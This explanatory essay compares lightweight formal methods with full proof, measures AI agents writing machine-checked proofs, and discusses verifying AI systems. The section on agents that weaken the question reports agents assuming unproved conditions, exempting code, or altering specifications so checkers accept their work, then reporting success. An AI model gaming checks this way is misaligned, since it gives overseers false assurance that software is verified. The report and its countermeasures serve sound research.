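A company that cannot justify proving a whole program correct can still use parts of formal verification, such as checking a small model of the program or testing the program against a specification that runs as code. Researchers call these lightweight formal methods. They take far less work than a full proof but can miss errors that a proof would expose. One of the best-documented examples is their use on ShardStore, a program that keeps customers' data on disk in Amazon's storage service S3. *Using Lightweight Formal Methods to Validate a Key-Value Storage Node* (Bornholt, Joshi and colleagues, 2021) describes that work.

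### Testing a key-value store against a model

ShardStore is a key-value store, which saves a piece of data (the value) under a name (the key) and returns it on request. A simple store needs *put*, *get* and *delete* operations. For speed, it might keep new entries in memory and write them to disk in batches, an operation called a flush.

Flushing should never change the answers users get, so the specification can be a much simpler program, an executable reference model that keeps every entry in one table in memory. Engineers run the same random sequence of operations on the store and the model and compare the results. This is a form of property-based testing, in which a person states a property and a tool generates inputs that might violate it. Suppose a programmer mistakenly makes *get* look on disk before memory.

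| Operation | Model | Store |
|---|---|---|
| Put "red" under key 7 | Saves it | Saves it in memory |
| Flush | Does nothing | Moves "red" to disk |
| Put "blue" under key 7 | Replaces "red" | Saves it in memory |
| Get key 7 | Returns "blue" | Returns "red" |

If the tester chose at random among four billion keys, *get* would almost never look up a key that was in the store, so Bornholt and colleagues favour keys that the test has already used. When a sequence fails, their tool removes operations and shrinks numbers as long as the failure persists. In one case it reduced 61 operations to six.

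A crash erases whatever is only in memory, so a correct store may still lose some recent entries. It must keep any entry it has reported as safely on disk, unless a later operation replaced it. The tester adds crashes to the random sequences and checks this rule after each restart. One ShardStore bug appeared only if a record ran just past the end of a disk page, a crash lost the overflow, and the end of the record's random identifier matched the two-byte marker that begins every record. The program then misread the damaged record and lost the next one. The identifier match alone has about a 1 in 65,536 chance.

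Another bug involved two tasks running at once. One task writes a new record and then saves a pointer to it. The other reclaims a region of the disk by copying every record that has a pointer and erasing the rest. If the second task runs between the first task's two steps, it erases the new record, and the first task then saves a pointer to a record that no longer exists. A model checker called Loom, which tries every order of steps in small tests, found the bug before anyone reviewed the code. ShardStore's largest tests have more than a million steps, too many for an exhaustive search, so the engineers built Shuttle, which tries orders at random.

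### What ShardStore's checks cost and missed

ShardStore has 44,048 lines of code, its reference models have 450, and the checks that use them have 8,422. The models and checks together are about a fifth of the size of the program. Two specialists worked on them for nine months and a third for three months. That is about 0.04 person-years per thousand lines of program, not counting the time of the engineers who later extended the checks, compared with 1.4 for the seL4 proof. VeriBetrKV, a verified key-value store, needed seven lines of proof for each line of program. At that ratio, ShardStore would have needed about 308,000 lines of proof.

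The checks kept 16 issues out of production. Five arose in ordinary operation, five involved crashes, and six involved tasks running at the same time. Two of the 16 were faults in the reference models.

The specialists first wrote the models in dedicated modelling languages, but switched to Rust, which ShardStore is written in, so that its engineers could maintain them. Those engineers also use the models in place of real components in ordinary tests, which forces them to keep the models up to date. This helps prevent models and code from drifting apart, as AWS later found had happened with the design and code of its DNS system. By 2021, people without a background in formal methods had been the last to edit 18% of the lines in the checks.

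Bornholt and colleagues' approach takes less work than a full proof but does not provide a proof's guarantee. If every check passes, they know only that the checks found no bug. They had no effective way to test crashes during concurrent operations and did not test what happens when the disk fills up. They knew of no bug that had reached production because the tests missed it, but said they could not rule one out. AWS's *How automated reasoning helps Amazon S3 innovate at scale* claims that this approach provides "nearly all of the benefits" of formal proof. Nobody has measured this, which would require finding the bugs that remain.

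S3 can tolerate some remaining bugs because it stores copies of each customer's data on several machines. If a crash damages the data on one machine, the result is mainly extra work to restore it from the others. The copies give less protection against a bug that affects several machines at once.

### Cedar

A mistake in an access-control system can be more serious, since it may let the wrong person read private data. AWS therefore combines testing with proof for its policy language, Cedar, as *How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) explains. The team wrote a 1,673-line model of Cedar in Lean and 5,714 lines of proof about it. They proved, for example, that Cedar denies a request if any applicable policy forbids it. The hardest proof concerns the validator, which checks policies before use. It shows that evaluating a policy the validator has accepted never causes a type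 error, such as asking whether one user is less than another.

AWS runs a separate Rust program, with 15,693 lines in its main components. The team tests whether it gives the same answers as the model on millions of random inputs. Some parts, such as the parser that reads policies, have no model, so the team tests properties of the Rust code directly. For example, printing a policy and reading it back should give the same policy.

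| Method | Bugs found |
|---|---|
| Proofs about the Lean model | 4, all in the validator |
| Comparing the Rust program with the model | 10, including mistakes in the model |
| Testing properties of the Rust program | 11, of which 8 were in reading or formatting policies |

One of the four bugs found by proof could make the validator run forever. Lean requires a proof that every function in the model finishes, and the team found the bug while writing one of these proofs. Random testing had missed it because the inputs that trigger it are extremely rare.

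Disselkoen and colleagues list nine bugs that the tests missed. In three cases, including the endless loop, the tests never generated an input that would trigger the bug. Another three needed malformed input, which the tests didn't systematically generate, and the last three were in functions that no test called. The proofs couldn't have found the parser bugs either, since the model has no parser.

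The team considered two ways to extend the proofs to the running code. One was to use Lean's ability to translate its own programs into C, but few engineers know Lean, and the generated code would be hard to debug. The other was to use tools for proving Rust code correct, such as Aeneas, but these lacked support for much of Rust's standard library. That limitation may be easing, since Ho and colleagues were using Aeneas to verify cryptographic code by 2026.

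### The small scope hypothesis

Random tests sample from a huge range of cases. An alternative is to check every case up to a small size. This relies on the small scope hypothesis, the claim that most faults in a design show up in some small instance.

If the key-value store has only two keys and two values, there are ten possible operations: four *puts*, two *gets*, two *deletes*, a flush and a crash. A computer can check all 10,000 sequences of four operations almost immediately, including the table's put, flush, put and get. But some faults appear only in longer sequences. The shortest one that exposed the DynamoDB bug had 35 steps, and ten operations form 10³⁵ sequences of that length.

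Engineers also have to scale down the program's internal limits. Triggering the fault in Ethereum's deposit contract takes 2³² deposits at full size, but only four in a tree with two levels. ShardStore's tests missed one bug because they used a very large cache, so the code that handles cache misses rarely ran. Someone found the bug in code review, and the tests found it too once the engineers made the cache smaller.

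The modelling language Alloy is designed around this hypothesis. Donaldson and his colleagues used it on SPIR-V, a standard language for GPU programs, whose rules for loops and branches were ambiguous. They wrote a small model of the rules and compared it with the standard's text, its test suites and its checking tool. Each disagreement revealed a fault in at least one of the four, and the standard now uses the team's simpler rules. Similar work on WGSL, a language for GPU programs in web browsers, led to changes in the WGSL standard.

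All the faults the researchers found in the two standards appeared in modest examples. After fixing these faults, they searched well beyond the size at which the last one had appeared and found no more. This supports the hypothesis, but they would have missed any fault that appears only in examples too large for Alloy to search.

### From GPUVerify to GraphicsFuzz

Donaldson has worked on both random testing and full verification of a single property. His tool GPUVerify tries to prove that a GPU program has no data races. A data race occurs when two threads use the same memory location, at least one of them writes to it, and nothing fixes their order. A GPU program may run thousands of threads, but a race involves only two, so GPUVerify checks an arbitrary pair and assumes the others may have written anything to shared memory.

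This simplification let GPUVerify handle most of the programs in the public benchmark collections, and the tool found several real races. The simplification also caused false alarms in programs whose safety depended on what other threads had written. The tool's SMT solvers were also unpredictable, and simplifying a program could make its proof much slower. Donaldson concludes that this unpredictability limited GPUVerify more than program size did.

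Donaldson then turned to the compilers that translate graphics programs for GPUs. Full proof was not an option because the graphics language only loosely specifies the precision of arithmetic, so a program has no single correct image. His tool GraphicsFuzz rewrites a program in ways that should not change its image, for instance by adding code that never runs, and compares the images from the two versions on the same device. A large difference suggests a compiler bug. The tool found bugs in every combination of GPU and driver that his team tested. One bug let a malicious web page on a Samsung phone capture the contents of other browser tabs. In 2018, Google bought the company he had founded around the tool.

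Donaldson found that fuzzing "just works". Developers quickly confirmed and fixed the bugs it found, and there were no false alarms. His experience doesn't compare the methods directly, though, because GPUVerify checks programs and GraphicsFuzz checks compilers. A successful GPUVerify proof also rules out every race in a program if the proof's assumptions hold, while the number of bugs GraphicsFuzz finds doesn't show how many are left.

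### A project that counted faults and days

Nobody seems to have run a controlled comparison of proof and lighter methods on the same system. The closest substitute is data from SHOLIS, a 19-person-year project to build a British naval system that warns when conditions are unsafe for helicopters to use a ship. *Is Proof More Cost-Effective Than Testing?* (King, Hammond et al., 2000) reports the faults found and the days spent in each phase of the project.

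Proofs about the specification found the most faults per day, followed by tests of the complete system. Proofs about the code found more faults per day than unit tests, even though the team had already done much of the unit testing. But according to the seminar slides *SHOLIS Analysis*, testing found most of the bugs overall.

The most efficient phase was itself a partial use of formal methods, since the proofs covered only the specification and engineers wrote them largely by hand. In most of the proofs, they worked out when each operation was possible. The proofs exposed 32 faults, but in ten cases the logic was fine and the engineer noticed the fault because writing the proof required understanding exactly what the specification meant. A tool that completed such proofs automatically might have missed these ten.

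The code proofs mostly found errors that could occur only in very unlikely circumstances, whereas unit and integration tests found several that could have arisen in realistic use. King and colleagues did not compare the severity of the faults, and they say the project was not a scientific experiment. Three of the four also worked for the company that owned the code-proof tools.

### When the extra cost of proof is worth paying

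Suppose a program has 20 serious bugs. Lighter checks cost $200,000 and remove 16 of them, while full proof costs $2 million and removes all 20. The extra $1.8 million removes four bugs, so it is worth paying only if those bugs would cost an average of more than $450,000 each.

Larger programs raise this threshold because the length of a proof tends to grow with the square of the length of the statement it proves. If the program and its specification double in size, the proof may cost $8 million. Lighter checks might cost $400,000 and leave eight bugs, so each bug would have to cost more than $950,000 to justify the proof. Frequent changes also raise the threshold, because engineers have to repair the proof, and so does an unclear specification. If two of the four bugs in the original example are in requirements that nobody stated, the proof removes only the other two, and the threshold rises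 to $900,000.

These conditions explain much of the difference between ShardStore and seL4. ShardStore is about five times as large as seL4, changes constantly, and runs in a service that can survive the loss of one machine. seL4 is small and changes slowly, and one fault in it can compromise everything that runs on it.

The case for full proof is strongest for bugs that are rare but expensive. AWS checks hundreds of millions of scenarios before it releases a new version of ShardStore, but S3 receives that many requests within minutes. The tests are deliberately harsher than ordinary requests, but events may still occur in service in an order too rare to appear in the tests.

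Rare bugs are even more dangerous when attackers are looking for them. If only one 64-bit number triggers a fault, 300 million random tests have about a 1 in 60 billion chance of finding it, but an attacker who reads the code may need only one attempt. Brooker and Desai therefore consider proof worth the effort at security boundaries. For example, the engineers of Firecracker, the AWS program that runs virtual machines, proved that key properties of the code that handles requests from a customer's machine hold whatever that machine sends.

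Proof can also justify an optimisation that would otherwise be too risky. Cedar can save time by examining only the policies that might apply to a request, but missing a policy that forbids the request could allow access that should be denied. The team proved that this shortcut never changes the decision in the Lean model. In the experiments reported in *Cedar* (2024), the shortcut made decisions 10 to 18 times faster on average for policies written with templates. Like Cedar's other proofs, this one does not cover the Rust program that AWS runs, which the team tests instead.

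## Experiments with proofs written by AI systems

AI systems can now do much of the work that made full proof expensive, and several research groups have measured how much time and money the systems need.

### How the loop works

The groups all use much the same method. An AI agent, a language model that can edit files and run programs, receives a statement and writes a proof of it. A proof checker accepts the proof or reports an error, which the agent uses to revise its attempt. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (Kan, Kan and Ertel, 2026) gives the example of proving that if P and Q are true, then Q and P are true. If the agent tries to prove Q by citing the assumption that P is true, the checker rejects that step. The agent gets back the line number, the error message and the remaining goal, Q, so it can tell that it cited the wrong assumption.

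As in the work by Ho and colleagues, people don't have to trust the proof, because the checker verifies it, but they still have to check the statement being proved. If the agent changed the statement to "if P and Q are true, then P is true", the checker would accept a correct proof of a less useful statement.

### Lemmas that people had already stated

Kan and colleagues tested the method on Iris, a Rocq library for reasoning about programs in which several tasks share memory. They deleted the proofs of all 4,257 lemmas in its four core modules, kept the statements, and had the coding agent Claude Code write new proofs without internet access. It proved every lemma in about 380 hours of model time, or just over five minutes per lemma. It proved 79% of them on the first attempt, and the hardest took 28 of the 30 allowed retries. Earlier AI systems had proved between 12% and 48% of the theorems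 in other Rocq collections. Claude Code also proved all 318 theorems in a library where one of those systems had proved only about one in eight.

The original Iris proofs had been public for years, so the model may have been trained on them. Kan and colleagues reply that the new proofs differ from the old ones, apart from trivial one-line cases. But a model trained on a proof could also produce a different version of it. Better evidence comes from 72 lemmas that nobody had yet proved in Lean. The agent proved all of them, 90% at the first attempt, although Rocq proofs of closely related lemmas already existed.

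*VeruSAGE* (Yang, Neamtu and colleagues, 2025) drew 849 tasks from eight systems written in Rust and verified with Verus. In each task, the agent had to prove one function or lemma whose specification was already written. The best of four models from 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5, completed 81% of the tasks, averaging 7.2 minutes and $5.61 per task. It also completed 83% of the 157 tasks from Atmosphere, an operating system whose code was not public when the model was trained.

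Its worst result was 37%, on software that manages groups of programs in a data centre. Many of those proofs need an inductive invariant, a property that holds at the start and, if it holds before a step, still holds after it. For example, a counter that starts at 0 and goes up by 2 at each step never reaches 7. But "the counter is not 7" isn't inductive, because it would be true of a counter at 5 and false one step later. The stronger property "the counter is even" is inductive, and it rules out 7. The proof needs this kind of stronger property, and the model often failed to find one.

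The researchers also gave the model proofs that Atmosphere's developers had not finished. In one file it proved ten lemmas in 12 minutes for $11, after pointing out that five of the specifications needed changes. In one, the stated property was that a list's first value never appears in the rest of the list. This is false for the list 1, 1, so the model restricted the property to lists without duplicates. The developers agreed with all five changes. The model also completed 16 of 17 proofs that people had partly written, but only six when it started from scratch.

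These experiments measure how well AI can prove statements that experts have already chosen. Yang, Neamtu and colleagues found no evidence that the models could break a whole project's goal into the right specifications and lemmas.

### The xv6 kernel

In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) used Claude Code agents to verify xv6, a small Unix-like kernel that MIT uses for teaching, with 6,657 lines of C and assembly. The proof took 102 days, starting with only an idea, and the October 2026 revision of the paper reports about 1.6 million lines of Rocq.

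Their theorem is about the bytes of the compiled kernel, so it doesn't depend on the compiler being correct. It covers eight processor cores, interrupts, devices that write directly to memory, and power failures at any moment. It also covers the start-up code and the assembly, which the seL4 proofs assume are correct. It relies on a detailed model of the RISC-V processor written in the Sail language.

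The agents also proved that if a user types "echo hello world", the system can print only "hello world" or one of a few listed errors. The theorem does not require the system to print anything, so a kernel that hung forever would satisfy it. Kaashoek and Zeldovich point out that anyone can run xv6 and see that it does print. The proofs do not establish that one process cannot learn another's secrets, which the seL4 team did prove for some configurations. The memory model allows less reordering than the RISC-V standard, so the theorem does not cover every RISC-V processor.

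The work exposed 13 bugs.

| Component | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| File system | 4 | Too many links to one file made a counter negative, and removing a link then crashed the kernel |
| Processes and scheduling | 3 | A request to stop process 0 marked some future process, which would die as soon as it started |
| Starting a program | 1 | The processor could run leftover instructions from an earlier program |
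| Serial port | 1 | Two parts of the kernel could write at once and overflow the output buffer |
| Start-up code | 1 | The kernel left out a setting that it needs on hardware that follows the specification |
| The search program *grep* | 1 | A line of 1,023 bytes or more silently ended the search |
| Sail model of the processor | 1 | One core could restore a memory mapping that another had just removed |
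| Sail's translation into Lean | 1 | The translation evaluated both sides of "and" when the first was already false |

People had missed the start-up bug because they had tested xv6 only on an emulator that turns the setting on by default. The last two bugs were in the trusted computing base. To look for more, the researchers ran 77 small tests on their model and on an emulator, a circuit board and a simulated processor, and found 35 differences. In the one serious case, their model of the disk carried out requests in order, but the emulated disk could reorder them, so they had to correct the model and repair the proofs that relied on it.

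### Why the ratio and the days are hard to compare

The proof has about 240 lines for every line of the kernel, roughly ten times the ratio for seL4, though these figures depend heavily on what one counts.

| What is counted | Lines of proof | Lines per line of kernel |
|---|---|---|
| All the Rocq files for xv6 | 1,597,440 | 240 |
| Without files that tools generated | 1,266,274 | 190 |
| Only the written files about the kernel | 724,667 | 109 |
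| seL4 in 2009 | 165,000 or 200,000 | 19 or 23 |

The full xv6 count includes proofs about user programs, whose code is not among the 6,657 lines. Reasoning about machine code also takes more steps than reasoning about C. Nobody was trying to keep the proof short. Agents were told to replace general commands that search for a proof with long, specific instructions, because the checker runs these faster. Agents also tend to write more than they need. In the *VeruSAGE* tasks that Sonnet 4.5 completed, its median proof had 24 lines, while the median human proof had nine. An agent later translated the xv6 proof into Lean, and the translation was about half as long.

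The time is also hard to compare. The xv6 proof took two people 102 days, or at most 0.56 person-years, while the original seL4 proof took about twenty. But the seL4 team had to build many of its tools, whereas the xv6 authors started with Iris and the Sail model. Kaashoek also helped write xv6, and both authors had been publishing on verified file systems since 2015. A company without such people would probably take longer. On the other hand, the seL4 team designed its kernel to be verified, while xv6 was not designed for that, and its concurrency makes it harder to verify.

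The computing cost less than $3,000 in subscriptions, plus the rental of several cloud machines. This understates the price of the work, because a subscription is a flat fee. The agents produced 235 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) and read 174 billion, all but 2.5 billion of them from a cache. At the metered prices that Yang, Neamtu and colleagues list for Sonnet 4.5, $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written, the output and uncached input alone would cost about $11,000, still far less than an engineer's annual salary.

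### What the people did

Kaashoek and Zeldovich typed 6,058 prompts totaling 160,091 words, about three times the length of their paper. Half of the prompts had 13 words or fewer, such as an instruction to finish the proof of one function. The long ones mostly told an agent which abstraction to use.

The agents were poor at finding abstractions themselves. They first wrote every specification for the file system in terms of the bytes on the disk, and the proofs became too complicated to finish. The researchers made them introduce files, directories and a directory tree as mathematical objects, and the agents then completed the work. The agents also needed help deciding which task owns which piece of shared memory at each moment.

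Several times an agent kept adding lemmas for days without getting closer to a proof. The researchers concluded that they had not understood the problem well enough when they set it. They threw the work away and started again with a more precise goal, and in three cases this took three attempts. It helped to have other agents review a design before anyone tried to prove it. On one difficult part of the proof, an agent had worked for about two days without making progress. After about ten rounds of review within a few hours, it finished that part in two hours.

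### Repairing the proof after a change

Recompiling the kernel breaks a proof about its compiled code, because even a small edit to the source can move functions to new addresses. People would be unlikely to put up with such frequent repairs, but the agents repaired the proof after each of 26 source updates. Among the 25 repairs that could be measured, the median took 35 minutes of agent time and two prompts. The longest took 12.2 hours, after a new check in the C code had changed a specification as well as the addresses. Together, these 25 repairs used 1.8% of the project's agent time.

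These times weaken the 1979 argument that every change might require as much work as the first proof, though the updates were mostly mechanical, and many of the seL4 changes that took a lot of work added new features. Changing the specifications was still slow. Strengthening the descriptions of the system calls to prove the "echo" theorem revealed problems one at a time, and each round took about an hour.

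### Security software in Ada

*The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) covers a wider range of software. Philipp, who works for the German security company secunet, had agents write both code and proofs in SPARK, a language based on Ada. The results include encryption algorithms, software for secure network connections and a messaging client. The prover discharged 49,280 proof obligations for about 78,000 lines of code. A tenth of the obligations come from a data structure that a person wrote.

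That total is a poor measure of how much the software is guaranteed to do. Philipp proved full functional correctness for the simpler algorithms, such as the AES cipher. For the encryption schemes meant to resist quantum computers and for the network protocols, he proved mainly that the code has no run-time errors, which does not rule out wrong answers.

In two cases, the proofs missed a mistake in the code. One encryption routine always packed two bits into each number, which is correct only for the smallest version of the scheme. Published test values for the larger versions exposed the mistake. In the other, the agent swapped two inputs when it calculated the keys for an SSH connection, a common way to log in to remote computers. The two sides appeared to connect normally because that stage does not use the affected keys, but the first encrypted message failed against OpenSSH, a standard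 implementation. The code had met all the proof obligations because none of them covered how to calculate the keys.

Philipp estimates that his approach took 20 to 40 times less human supervision than comparable proof by hand. He based the estimate on one algorithm, FrodoKEM. A junior developer had needed about six weeks, or 240 hours, to write a similar program and prove it free of run-time errors. Philipp needed about six hours, a ratio of 40. Including the time he spent reviewing and writing instructions for the agents lowers the ratio to about 20. He calls the comparison illustrative only, and a senior developer would probably have narrowed the gap.

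### Agents that weaken the question

When an agent can't prove a statement, it may find another way to make the checker accept its work. In Philipp's first project, the agent told the prover to assume the conditions it could not prove, and then reported success. After he forbade this, the agent began marking parts of the code as exempt from proof. He could not ban all exemptions because some code, such as code that opens network connections, needs them.

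In *VeruSAGE*, Sonnet 4 cheated on 14% of the tasks, Sonnet 4.5 on 7% and GPT-5 on 2% when they had no tool to detect cheating. The models assumed what they had to prove, marked functions as already verified, or changed the conditions that must hold before and after a function runs. When the researchers gave the models a cheating detector and told them to use it, the rate fell below 1.5% for every model. Kan and colleagues likewise block edits that add assumptions, then check that every lemma is still there with its original statement.

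A changed condition can be hard to notice. An agent that struggles to prove binary search correct could add the requirement that the list be empty, which would make the proof easy but the function useless. If another verified function calls binary search on a non-empty list, though, that function's proof will fail because the requirement isn't met. Kaashoek and Zeldovich rely on this effect. They don't check every specification inside the kernel, because a bad one should prevent the agents from proving the theorem about the whole system. People then have to read only the definitions behind that theorem. For the theorem about console output, these come to 4,627 lines, plus about 21,000 for the Sail model.

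Nothing else in the proof uses the final theorem, so no later step can expose its faults. Late in the project, an agent reported that the theorem about crashes was empty. The theorem assumed that the computer started with a fresh disk after every power failure, so it did not address whether data would survive a crash. An agent had recorded this in the design notes, but the authors had not read them in full and learned of it only when they asked whether all the work was finished.

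This behaviour also makes errors in proof checkers more worrying. An honest author is unlikely to hit one by accident, but an agent that makes thousands of attempts and keeps whatever the checker accepts is closer to an adversary searching for one. Checking the proof with a second, independent checker would reduce the risk, since both would need to accept the same false step.

### Kleppmann's forecast

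In December 2025 Martin Kleppmann, a computer scientist at the University of Cambridge, predicted that AI would bring formal verification into the mainstream of software engineering. He expected proofs to become much cheaper, and thought people would need them more as AI wrote more code than anyone could review. He also expected the difficulty to move from writing proofs to writing specifications.

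The results of 2026 support him on cost and specifications, but they are weak evidence of mainstream use because nearly all of them come from laboratories. xv6 is a teaching system, Philipp describes his SSH and messaging software as prototypes, and the Iris lemmas already had proofs. The work by Ho and colleagues on code from Microsoft's cryptographic library and the repair of Ochem's old SPARK proof are closer to products. Uses like Ochem's may spread soonest, because the specification already exists and the owner already wants the proof.

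Cheaper proofs would also affect other companies' decisions, but by less than the savings on proof writing suggest. In the earlier example of a program with 20 serious bugs, full proof cost $2 million and removed four more bugs than checks costing $200,000. Suppose half of the $2 million pays for specifications and design, and AI cuts the other half by a factor of 20. Full proof then costs $1.05 million, and it is worth the extra money if the four bugs would cost more than $212,500 each on average, compared with $450,000 before. Many more programs would meet that threshold, but most ordinary business software probably still would not.

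## What the record predicts for verifying AI systems

"Verifying AI" can mean proving that software written by an AI system is correct, proving properties of the ordinary software that runs a model and limits what it can do, or proving how a trained model will behave. The record is a good guide to both kinds of software but a poor one to trained models. Past successes such as seL4, Intel's execution cluster and the Météor line were small enough to verify, changed slowly, and had exact specifications and a well-understood environment.

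| What someone wants to verify | Size | Stability | Specification | Environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software written by AI | From one function to a large system | May change many times a day | Exact for encryption, vague for most business software | Same as for software written by people |
| Software that runs and confines a model | From a small gateway to a large serving system | Changes as engineers add optimisations | Exact for the computation and for access rights | Networks, GPUs and attackers |
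| Behaviour of a trained model | Thousands to about a trillion learned numbers | Retraining can change all of them | Exact for small changes to an input, none accepted for harmlessness | Anything users may ask, and whatever they do with the answer |

### Software written by AI

A proof checker applies the same rules to a program whoever wrote it, so the earlier evidence applies almost unchanged to programs written by AI. *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a call for proposals from the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), cites a benchmark of 12,504 formal specifications. Given only the specification, language models wrote programs that passed verification for 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. The benchmark supplied the specifications, which most companies lack.

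AI systems also write software that nobody proves correct, even in the field of verification. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on an annual contest between tools that try to prove properties of neural networks. Two researchers had Claude Code write the second-place tool, Vibecheck, over two months. Its description mentions no proof that the tool is correct. When a tool reports that a property holds, the organisers accept the answer unless another tool produces a valid counterexample. A wrong answer loses 150 points and a correct one earns 10, so the teams have good reason to be careful, but checking answers this way is still a form of testing.

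### Keystone and the software that runs a model

Keystone, a project by Donaldson and colleagues at Imperial College London and EPFL in Switzerland, aims to build inference software for language models with machine-checked proofs. Inference software receives requests, runs the trained model on GPUs and returns text one token at a time. A company that offers a language model usually serves many customers from the same machines. ARIA is funding the project, which began in 2026 and has no results yet.

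Donaldson chose inference because it has a clean specification, which is unusual for a large system. The model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, stay fixed while it runs. Given the weights and the text so far, a fixed mathematical function determines a score for every possible next token. A simple reference program could compute this function from the beginning for each token, serving one customer at a time. It would be far too slow, so real servers use several optimisations:

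- Continuous batching processes many customers' requests together and lets new ones join as others finish.
- Prefix caching saves the intermediate results for a piece of text, so that the server can reuse them when another request starts the same way.
- Paged attention divides the saved results into blocks that can lie anywhere in memory, with a table recording which request uses which block.

The aim is to prove that the optimised server refines the mathematical function. Suppose Alice and Bob both send prompts that start with the same 1,000 tokens. The server computes the results for those tokens once, stores them in labelled blocks, and uses them for both prompts. This is safe if every block contains exactly what the reference program would have computed for the tokens in the block's label. Suppose a bug releases a block that Bob's request still needs, and the server overwrites it with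 results from Carol's prompt. Bob's answer would then depend on Carol's text, which never happens in the reference program, so the refinement proof would fail and expose the bug.

A proof of the computation therefore also gives customers some isolation from one another, but the isolation is incomplete because the function doesn't specify how long a reply should take. If Bob gets an unusually quick reply, he may infer that somebody recently sent a prompt with the same beginning. Spectre exploited a similar omission, and here too engineers would have to state the timing requirement before they could prove that a system meets it.

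Rounding complicates the specification. The mathematical function uses real numbers, but GPUs round their results, so the order of additions matters. In the common 32-bit format, evaluating 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 from left to right gives 0, because the format cannot represent 100,000,001. Subtracting before adding the 1 gives 1. Batching can change the order of additions, and if two tokens have nearly equal scores, a tiny difference can change which one the server picks. The theorem must either fix the order or bound how far the scores may differ from the exact ones.

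The proof would also have to assume that the GPU and its compiler work correctly, unless somebody verified those too. The bugs that GraphicsFuzz found in GPU compilers give Donaldson reason to be wary of this assumption, although those compilers were for graphics.

Even a complete proof would not show that the model's answers are true or harmless. If the weights produce the wrong date for a battle, the reference program returns that date, and a correct server must return it too.

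ARIA's call suggests other targets that would similarly confine a model. One is a gateway that every output must pass through before it reaches a user or a tool. A proof would show that no output can bypass the checks, but not that the checks recognise harmful text. Another is a runtime for AI agents in which an agent can use only the files and tools for which it holds a capability, much like a program on seL4. ARIA assumes that an attacker may already control the agent, as the attackers of the Little Bird helicopter already controlled a program on board. The proof limits the damage to what the agent has permission to do, so an agent allowed to read a customer's email and send messages could still forward the email to a stranger.

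A gateway or a capability system closely resembles the systems that have been verified successfully in the past, because it can be as small as seL4 and engineers can say exactly what it must do. A full serving system is harder to verify because it is larger and engineers keep changing it to make it faster.

### The behaviour of a trained model

Some properties of neural networks are easy to write as formulas. The best-known is local robustness, which says that small changes to a particular input never change the network's answer. Longuet, Elouazzani and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Verification of Local Robustness of a Classification Algorithm*, studied networks that detect faults in the spinning wheels that turn a satellite. For an input *s* with a range from *a*ᵢ to *b*ᵢ around each of its numbers, the property is:

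for every *x*, if *a*ᵢ ≤ *x*ᵢ ≤ *b*ᵢ for every *i*, then class(*x*) = class(*s*)

A tiny network shows how a tool proves this. It takes two numbers, *x* and *y*, and reports a fault if the following margin is positive:

margin = (*x* − *y*) − max(0, *x* + *y* − 1)

The "max" is a ReLU, a function used in many networks that replaces negative numbers with 0. At *x* = 0.8 and *y* = 0.3 the margin is 0.4, so the network reports a fault. To prove that it still does so when each number changes by up to 0.1, we must show that the margin stays above 0. With those changes, *x* lies between 0.7 and 0.9 and *y* between 0.2 and 0.4, so *x* − *y* is at least 0.3 and the ReLU gives at most 0.3. Ranges alone show only that the margin is at least 0, which doesn't rule out a tie.

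The tool therefore splits the problem into two cases. If *x* + *y* is at most 1, the ReLU gives 0 and the margin is at least 0.3. If *x* + *y* is more than 1, the margin simplifies to 1 − 2*y*, which is at least 0.2. The margin is positive in both cases, so the property holds.

Ten ReLUs allow up to 1,024 cases, and a hundred allow about 10³⁰. Good tools split a ReLU into cases only when the ranges leave its case undecided, but the worst case still grows exponentially. The satellite networks each had one hidden layer of ten neurons, small enough that the tool always reached an answer. Longuet and colleagues could not verify the whole fault detector, because nobody had designed the software that prepares the networks' inputs with verification in mind. Local robustness also doesn't guarantee correctness. If the network misses a fault in *s*, a proof of robustness shows that it misses the same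 fault in every nearby input.

The competition gives an idea of the networks that researchers are now trying to verify.

| Networks in VNN-COMP 2026 | Parameters in the largest | Numbers in an input |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence classification | 4,000 | 30 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 |
| Vision transformers | 76,000 | 3,072 |
| Image generation | 68 million | 5 |
| VGGNet16, an image classifier | 138 million | About 150,000 |

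A network's entry doesn't mean that a tool proved anything about it. Even the largest network entered, VGGNet16, is far smaller than a modern language model. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in 2025, has about a trillion parameters, some 7,000 times as many. The gap is wider still for the transformers among the entries, which are the kind of network behind language models.

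AI systems are hard to verify partly because of their size, but also because a robustness proof covers only the neighbourhood of one input, while people can type anything into an assistant. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible 20-token prompts, so proofs about the neighbourhoods of a thousand prompts would cover almost none of the others.

The field is growing. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, counted 8 teams and 25 sets of problems, and a year later there were 11 teams and 30 sets. The organisers are still settling basic rules. Earlier contests accepted counterexamples that were within a small tolerance of breaking the specification, so in principle one tool could prove a property, another could refute it, and both could count as correct. Under the 2026 rules, the input of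 a counterexample must satisfy the specification exactly. If the output misses by no more than 0.0001, the tool still gets full points, but the organisers don't penalise a rival that claims to have proved the property, so two contradictory answers can still both earn points. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that rounding can decide borderline cases.

Most formal methods research on robots has not covered learned components. *Revisiting Formal Methods for Autonomous Robots* (Azaiez, Anisi and colleagues, 2025) found 181 relevant papers from 2007 to 2024, only 31 of which applied formal methods to a component such as a neural network.

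There is no accepted formula for "the assistant does no harm". The same paragraph about lethal doses of a drug may help a nurse prevent an accident and help someone else commit a murder, so a formula about the text alone cannot distinguish the two uses. One could train a second network to classify text as harmful and try to prove that the assistant never produces text the classifier would flag. That property is exact, but the specification would then include the classifier's mistakes.

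### Machine learning in aviation rules

Aviation authorities have to approve particular systems, so they have to settle these questions. A neural network doesn't fit the low-level requirements of DO-178C, because its weights come from training data and nobody can trace an individual weight to a requirement.

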